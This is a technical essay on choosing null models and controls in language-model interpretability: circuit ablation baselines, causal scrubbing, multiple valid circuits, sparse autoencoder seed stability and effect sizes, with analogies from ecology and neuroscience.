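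The component circuits had looked convincing against a random control. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with randomly chosen components from outside it, matched for number and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random components for every task except Boolean logic, where the difference was small.

The match can't have been exact in every case. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and under EAP-IG over 90% of the average circuit consisted of MLP blocks. A circuit of 20 parts would contain about 19 of the 26 blocks, which leaves seven for the control. If heads filled the remaining places, the control would probably do less damage than an exactly matched one.

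Even a perfect match of this kind is a weaker control than another task's circuit. Suppose every text task needs the same 15 parts and addition needs five more, so the addition circuit has 20. A control from outside the circuit contains none of the 15, so it must do less damage. Another task's circuit contains the same 15 and a few parts of its own, so any difference in damage must come from what is specific to addition. That circuit was also found by the same search, so any bias in the search affects both.

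The overlaps between circuits suggest that circuits for different tasks are similar partly because the tasks use the same parts of the model and partly because the same method found them. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. For component circuits found by EAP-IG, the overlap between different tasks averaged 0.56. Between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, it was only 0.23, so changing the method changed a circuit more than changing the task did.

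Another task's circuit can also be too strict a null. The two halves of ARC presumably draw on the same knowledge, so comparing one with the other hides a real effect, which is the Narcissus effect. In the example, removing the 15 shared parts alone might reduce accuracy to its minimum, and the gap would then be zero even though five parts are specific to addition. Li and Subramani checked for this by separating the parts that two tasks share from those that only one uses. The parts exclusive to addition were specific, since removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

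The number of tasks limits what such a comparison can prove. With five other circuits, a task's own circuit would do the most damage one time in six by chance alone. A stronger test would randomly reassign all six circuits among the tasks and average the damage across tasks, as Harris does with recording sessions. There are 720 possible assignments, so the p-value could be as low as 1/720.

It would also help to test the circuit on other versions of its own task, where it ought to work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 136 such comparisons across four tasks and three models, and found that a circuit for one version often failed on another. In one task, which varied the position of the relevant item, the overlap between circuits fell from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. So a circuit that outperforms circuits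 from unrelated tasks may explain only the version of the task that the researcher used.

### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Ablation tests which parts matter, but a researcher often also has a theory of what each part computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests such theories with a constrained shuffle.

Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and a researcher believes that one of its parts computes only whether the first number is greater than 3. If this is right, replacing that part's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't change how well the network performs, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Parts that the researcher considers irrelevant can take their activations from any input. The method works backward from the output and makes all the permitted kinds of swap at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random.

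This resembles the shuffles that move labels only between tokens at the same position or only within one type of text. The theory defines the groups, and activations move only within them. But here the researcher hopes that the shuffled version will perform as well as the original, so a vague theory has an advantage. A theory that treats every input as different allows no swaps, so the shuffled version is identical to the original and gets a perfect score. A null model that preserves everything in the data can't detect anything for the same reason.

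The score places the loss of the scrubbed model between two others. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The better reference is the loss of the original model, and the worse one is its loss when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss).

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Three versions of their theory recovered 88%, 84% and 72%, and the most detailed version recovered the least. They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "Vernon Dursley" completes a later "Durs" with "ley". Their first theory recovered 35%. Several changes, which mostly let information flow along more paths, raised this to 86%. Some of that rise may have come simply from permitting fewer swaps.

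The shuffled-answer baseline makes these percentages hard to interpret, because a confident model has a very large loss when its answers are wrong. The bracket model's loss was 0.0003. If it is equally confident about every sequence, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997, and its loss on each wrong answer would be about 8.1. If half the sequences are balanced, shuffling makes half the answers wrong, for an average loss of about 4.06. A model that gave each answer a probability of one half, whatever the sequence, would have a loss of 0.69 and score 83%. But a lower score of 72% could come from a model that is as confident as the original and wrong on only 14% of sequences.

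One of the researchers later wrote in the comments that their biggest regret about the work was misjudging how to interpret these numbers. A better reference would be a false theory with the same number and size of groups, but with inputs assigned to them at random. Running the same swaps on it would show how much of the score depends on the original theory grouping the inputs correctly. Even then, the method could not distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

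### Many circuits that work

More than one circuit could pass all of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it, they found 85 circuits that each did this perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in a circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

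Some of the 85 may be the same circuit with extra connections that have no effect. Six such connections can be included or left out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. These extra connections can't explain the many interpretations of a single circuit, which assign different logic to the same neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but didn't make the explanation unique.

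Méloux and colleagues also found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This agrees with the warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. But these networks do compute the gate, so finding a circuit in one isn't a false positive, although it would be a mistake to believe that the circuit is the only one.

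Two-bit inputs have only four combinations, so different circuits can easily agree on all of them. But Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could do IOI with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time and had a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%.

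They describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice the chance level. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random selections of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The real circuits share 96, even though the search penalised overlap. Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starts found circuits that all shared 20 edges. That is a tiny part of any one circuit, but random selections of this size would almost never share even one edge across all 20. A uniform selection is a weak null, since any working circuit needs edges from the input and to the output. Still, the circuits seem to share a small core of edges, while the rest can vary widely.

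Some of their other results also suggest a core. The researchers intersected many circuits and found three edges that, on their own, chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing these edges from circuits the search had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. When the search was barred from using them, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues nonetheless argue that the core is not essential, because the search could avoid it when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. In the full model, disabling any one of the three edges also left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although disabling any two reduced it to about 31%.

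Their explanation for the many circuits is that the final scores are roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. There are so many possible selections of edges that many different ones add up to nearly the same total. A circuit chooses the correct one of two names as long as its total falls on the right side of a threshold.

The search itself also introduces variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each set of prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. But many of these circuits performed poorly, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work well. In one model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on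 at least about 70% of prompts.

Outperforming random circuits is evidence that a circuit is sufficient or important for the task, but not that it is the mechanism. The evidence is weaker if an automatic search found the circuit, because the search tried many combinations of edges, while the random circuits were drawn without a search. Running the same search on every surrogate would be a fairer comparison.

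Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes could be adapted to circuit search. A researcher could give each pair of names an arbitrary but fixed right answer, which GPT-2 has had no reason to learn, and search for a circuit that produces it on new sentences with the same names. If the search often succeeded, it would be assembling circuits for tasks the model doesn't do, and a perfect score on IOI would be much less informative. If it failed, the IOI circuits would at least depend on something GPT-2 had learned, even if there were many of them.

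## What the cases share and where language models differ from brains and islands

An ecologist who shuffles records of which birds live on which islands and an interpretability researcher who disables random parts of a language model both want to know whether something simpler would have given the same result. The table compares the eight cases and gives one fairly strict null model for each, as it applies to language models.

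| Case | Test statistic | What the surrogates keep | What they destroy | Exchangeable unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire together | Coincidences, or the checkerboard score | How often each latent fires, and how many fire on each token, within each type of text | Which latents share tokens | Tokens or blocks of text of the same type |
| Latents a fixed distance apart | Coincidences at that distance | The number of firings in each short window | Exact positions within the window | Positions within a window |
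| Slow signals | Correlation between a latent and a label | The drift within each document | The pairing of latent and label | Whole documents |
| Population structure | Variance explained, or the effect of a push | Means and covariances | All other structure | None, since each surrogate is a fresh draw |
| Wiring | Counts of small patterns | Each node's number of connections, and the order of layers and tokens | Which nodes connect | Targets in the same layer and on the same token |
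| SAEs on random networks | Labelling, probing and editing scores | The architecture, the text and the size of the weights | What training taught the model | Whole training runs |
| Probes | Accuracy on new examples | Word frequency, length, position and similar properties | The link between activations and the property | Labels of examples that match on those properties |
| Circuits | Damage when the circuit is disabled | Parts that every task needs, and the search method | The link between a circuit and its task | The assignment of circuits to tasks |

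As with Parra's untrained networks, the size of the gap matters more than the p-value when the surrogates are random networks or activations drawn from a normal distribution.

### The mistakes that recur

Most of the false positives come from surrogates that preserve too few properties of the real data. Much of the nestedness among mammals on mountain ranges arose because some species are common, and neurons that are close together form triangles whether or not the triangles have a function. Researchers usually knew about these simpler properties but had difficulty building them into a shuffle.

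The opposite mistake is to use a null model that preserves the effect being tested, as in the Narcissus effect, which leads researchers to miss real effects. If a result is significant against a loose null but not against a strict one, the loose null may have kept too little or the strict one may have kept part of the effect, and it is hard to tell which from the data alone.

Researchers also sometimes treat the surrogates differently from the real data. Dithered spikes vanished when the analysis binned them, and an axis fitted to the real labels gave those labels an advantage over the shuffled ones. This mistake is easier to catch, because a researcher can treat one surrogate as the real dataset and run the whole analysis on it, including generating new surrogates. Over many repeats, about 5% of the results should be significant at the 0.05 level.

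The same method can measure how much a loose null leaves out. The researcher generates datasets from the strict null and tests them against the loose one. If 60% are significant, the extra property that the strict null preserves is enough to produce a "discovery" most of the time.

### Experiments on the model

Ecologists can rarely experiment on an archipelago, but a researcher can set any activation in a language model to any value and run the same text again. The researcher therefore only needs a co-occurrence table to produce a list of candidates short enough to test.

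Interventions need controls too, and *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating circuits, borrows one from the study of brain damage. If damage to one area impairs speech but not vision, the area might still be important for many other things. Neuropsychologists look for a second area whose damage impairs vision but not speech, and call the pair of results a double dissociation. The guide extends this to a grid that records how much disabling each circuit (row) harms each task (column). If the circuits are specific, the large numbers lie on the diagonal. Li and Subramani's comparison of six tasks is close to such a grid.

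The guide also describes the reverse test, which interpretability researchers rarely try. They would train the model until it loses a behaviour, then check whether the supposed mechanism has changed. A change would support the claim more strongly than no change would count against it, because training might suppress the behaviour in a later part of the model and leave the mechanism intact.

Researchers can also save checkpoints that record how a model develops during training. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* points out that a medical trial can establish a cause because the treatment comes before the outcome, whereas a test against surrogates usually lacks this order in time. Checkpoints can supply it. For instance, if competition between two latents made one of them rare, the rare latent's direction should have been active more often earlier in training. Finding this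 wouldn't prove causation, but it would help researchers decide whether a strict null had hidden a real effect.

### Training the same autoencoder again

Researchers can retrain an SAE with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights, but nobody can rerun the settling of an archipelago. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the language model, the text and its order the same. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

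Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, but about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight.

That last figure is surprisingly high, because if every latent had an independent 42% chance of a partner in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would have none after eight tries. So some latents must come back almost every time, and others almost never. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found this pattern in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for which they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The average chance that a latent reappeared in another run was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near that average.

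Thirty percent is far above chance but far below what one would expect if SAEs simply uncovered a fixed list of features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match of 0.7 or better, so a significance test of the 30% would give a tiny p-value.

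The rotation is a slightly loose null because it also turns the dictionary away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. In a second check that addresses this, Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in the SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents per token. The median for the second-best matches was 0.03 or less.

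The stability of latents depends heavily on the training settings. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in both of two other runs. About 64% were stable with 64 active latents per token and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256. Most latents in that last SAE rarely fired, though even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

The amount of training data also matters, and an SAE can perform well without having had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched the large run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the large run. The 29% should be compared with the overlap between two 500-million-token runs, which may itself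 be well below 100%.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically in *Position* that researchers can get consistent latents by choosing the right kind of SAE. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, but this is the average cosine between paired latents, not the share above a threshold. If three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.2, the average would be 0.80. So their result conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's than it seems.

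Consistency alone isn't evidence of truth, because starting every run from the same seed produces it trivially. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, improved agreement between runs by forcing the latents into a strict order. That should make findings easier to reproduce, but some of the agreement could come from the constraint instead of the language model.

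Training SAEs with new seeds also replicates only the SAE, not the language model. Testing a claim about what language models in general learn requires several independently trained language models, which take much more compute.

### Latents are partly a product of the dictionary

Latents are harder to study than bird species because the set of latents depends on the SAE's size, settings and seed, whereas a bird species exists whether or not anyone surveys its island.

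Many of the latents that fail to reappear have accurate labels, which suggests they are not just noise. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often choose different axes for the same space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions, and another uses

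(−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

in terms of the first three. These are also perpendicular and have length 1, so they describe exactly the same space. But no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, and a researcher with a threshold of 0.7 would conclude that none of the latents had reappeared. In their GPT-2 experiments, the unstable latents of one run did lie in much the same subspace as those of another.

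The unstable latents also contributed less to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues disabled groups of stable and unstable latents, with four times as many in the unstable groups because unstable latents are less active. Disabling the stable latents still made both the reconstruction and the predictions much worse than disabling the unstable ones did.

This weakens claims about particular latents. If a second SAE shares 42% of the first one's latents, and each latent's chance of being shared is independent, it would contain both members of a pair only about 18% of the time. If possible, a researcher should repeat the whole analysis on several SAEs and report how often the result recurs. For latents that don't reappear, a claim about the subspace may be the best available.

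### Exact activations and almost unlimited text

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so neuroscientists average over many trials. A language model has no such noise, apart from tiny rounding differences, so one run is enough to measure a latent's response to an input. Any larger change in the output after an intervention is caused by the intervention.

The randomness in a test then has to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of text or the random seed. A p-value for one fixed prompt has no clear meaning until the researcher says what could have been different. If the claim is about sentences with two names in general, the prompts should vary in wording, because a thousand copies of one template with different names are closer to one observation than to a thousand.

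Text is also plentiful, which is mostly an advantage, but with enough of it even very small effects become statistically significant. Suppose two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and, for simplicity, that tokens are independent. In a million tokens they should coincide about 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so an excess of 30% is three standard deviations. With 100 million tokens, an excess of 3% is enough to reach three standard deviations, and with 10 billion, 0.3% is enough.

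Diamond had 41 islands and could detect only large effects. A researcher studying a language model can use billions of tokens, so nearly any flaw in the null model, such as text types that are slightly too broad, will produce a significant result. The p-value then mostly reflects how much text the researcher used, and so does the z-score, which grows with the square root of the sample size.

So the claim has to rest on the size of the effect. A researcher could decide beforehand how large an excess would be interesting, then report the observed excess with a range of uncertainty, for example 3% more coincidences than in the surrogates. Plausible variations of the null give some idea of which excesses are too small to matter. If dividing the text into types a little differently changes the expected count by 5%, an excess of 3% means little, however small its p-value.

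### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even when an effect is large compared with a well-matched null model, several incompatible explanations can still fit it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a deeper problem than false positives.

The paper distinguishes two reasons for this. In underspecification, the data are too limited to choose between explanations that fit equally well, which mainly affects probes and SAEs. In overdetermination, the model contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior on their own. This mainly affects ablation and circuit searches.

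A small example from the paper illustrates overdetermination. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher sets B to zero, the network still works, so A looks like the circuit. Setting A to zero instead makes B look like the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

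A null model doesn't help either. Suppose the network also has 100 parts that do nothing. A and B would each beat 100 of the 102 possible single-part circuits, so they would do equally well in a comparison with random circuits.

More interventions resolve this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, and the circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1. Only the circuit with both parts is always right. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends that they report all the explanations that fit until they find out. In this example, they would report that either pathway is enough.

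Interventions don't always identify a single explanation. In their small "exclusive or" network, Méloux and colleagues also started from two different algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps of each. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways in total. Across all the networks they trained, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match.

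Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This makes it less likely that the problem disappears with size, though the network is still much smaller than a language model. Some researchers may not mind having several explanations if each lets them predict and control the model, but the problem matters more to anyone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses.

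### What neuroscience methods missed in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand, a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip. The chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The "behaviours" were the first moments of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

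"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 kept every game from starting. Disabling any of the rest stopped some games but not others, and in some cases only one. If that one game was Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude that the transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

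The processor has no transistors specific to one game. Each transistor is part of something simple, such as a circuit for adding two numbers, that only one of the three games happened to need. No null model would have caught this mistake, because the effect of each removal was real and perfectly repeatable. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would even form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording suggest that tasks which isolate one operation, such as repeating the same sum, would have given more meaningful results. Similarly, a language model circuit that only one of six tasks needs may still do something general that the other five don't need.

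Other methods did no better. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording think differences between stages of the game probably caused this. If so, this is another example of the slow-signal problem, and a test that preserved the drift might not have found the effect. A method that infers influence from timing found some true connections between parts of the chip and missed others. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, several of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches are correct but explain little about how the chip computes.

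An engineer would want to see the chip's hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions one after another. None of the methods revealed it. Jonas and Kording applied the methods in a deliberately naive way. A chip also differs from both a brain and a language model because a small team designed it in neat modules, but those modules should have made the hierarchy easier to find.

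### Planting a known answer

Jonas and Kording recommend that researchers test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. In interpretability this usually means building a known answer into the data, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial activations. Researchers can then measure how often a method misses something that is there, in addition to the false positives they measure with a null model.

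Song and colleagues planted 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with up to three active at a time. They scored SAEs by finding the best pairing of true and learned directions and averaging the cosine across pairs. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs scored 0.63.

The second score, from the standard SAE, is probably hardly better than chance, because random directions in eight dimensions are often fairly close together. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 against the true ones, so even a planted test needs a null model. The chance level falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and would be below 0.2 with 16,000 latents in 768 dimensions.

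Song and colleagues got their impressive TopK result after giving the SAE the true number of directions and the true number active at once, two numbers that nobody knows for a language model. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking on GPT-2, where SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent between seeds than TopK SAEs, so the best method on planted data may not be the best on real activations.

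Gerasimov and colleagues used planted data to test an explanation for the unstable latents in GPT-2, rather than to test a method. They created features confined to a low-dimensional subspace and trained SAEs with different seeds. The SAEs recovered the subspace, but individual latents didn't match the true features. The researchers think the same thing happens in GPT-2, and the experiment shows that this explanation is at least possible.

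A compromise would be to plant a feature in real activations. A researcher could choose a random direction, add a little of it to the model's activations whenever a certain kind of passage occurs, and train an SAE on the result. The activations would otherwise keep their real structure. Varying the amount added would show how strong a feature has to be before the SAE finds it, and would make a negative result easier to interpret.

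### Looking at examples first

Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that interpretability is too young to rely on summary numbers. Mature sciences usually have a few well-defined hypotheses, and one measurement can often decide between them. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept, and a single number is not much help in finding out which hypotheses to consider.

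Olah and Jermyn also worry about measuring the wrong thing precisely. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical averages, spreads and correlations, but they look completely different on a graph. Olah and Jermyn's own team had a similar problem with a method for training dictionaries. The summary statistics were promising, and the researchers only realised that they were misleading after looking at individual features.

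Their alternative is to look for patterns too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke didn't need a p-value when he saw cells through a microscope, because no lens could have produced such an image by accident. That would have been true even if he had looked at a hundred dull things first.

The criticism of summary statistics holds for some of the cases here, and using a null model doesn't correct for a badly chosen statistic. For example, average labelling scores didn't show that many latents in random networks responded to single tokens.

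But detailed structure is harder to trust in a language model than under a microscope, because the text has so much structure of its own. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this problem for saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. The maps can look detailed just because the image is. They say that a researcher must consider every possible source of the structure before crediting the network. Null models help researchers do this. For example, the latent for "Stark" is structured even though it came from a random network.

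Much of the disagreement goes away if exploration and confirmation have different standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which argues for formal tests, exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher browsing latents for ideas doesn't need 1,000 surrogates. Tests become necessary once the researcher claims that a latent stands for a concept or that a circuit does a task, and they should use text that was not used in the discovery. Interpretability researchers can easily get new text, whereas ecologists often have to test an idea on the same islands that suggested it.
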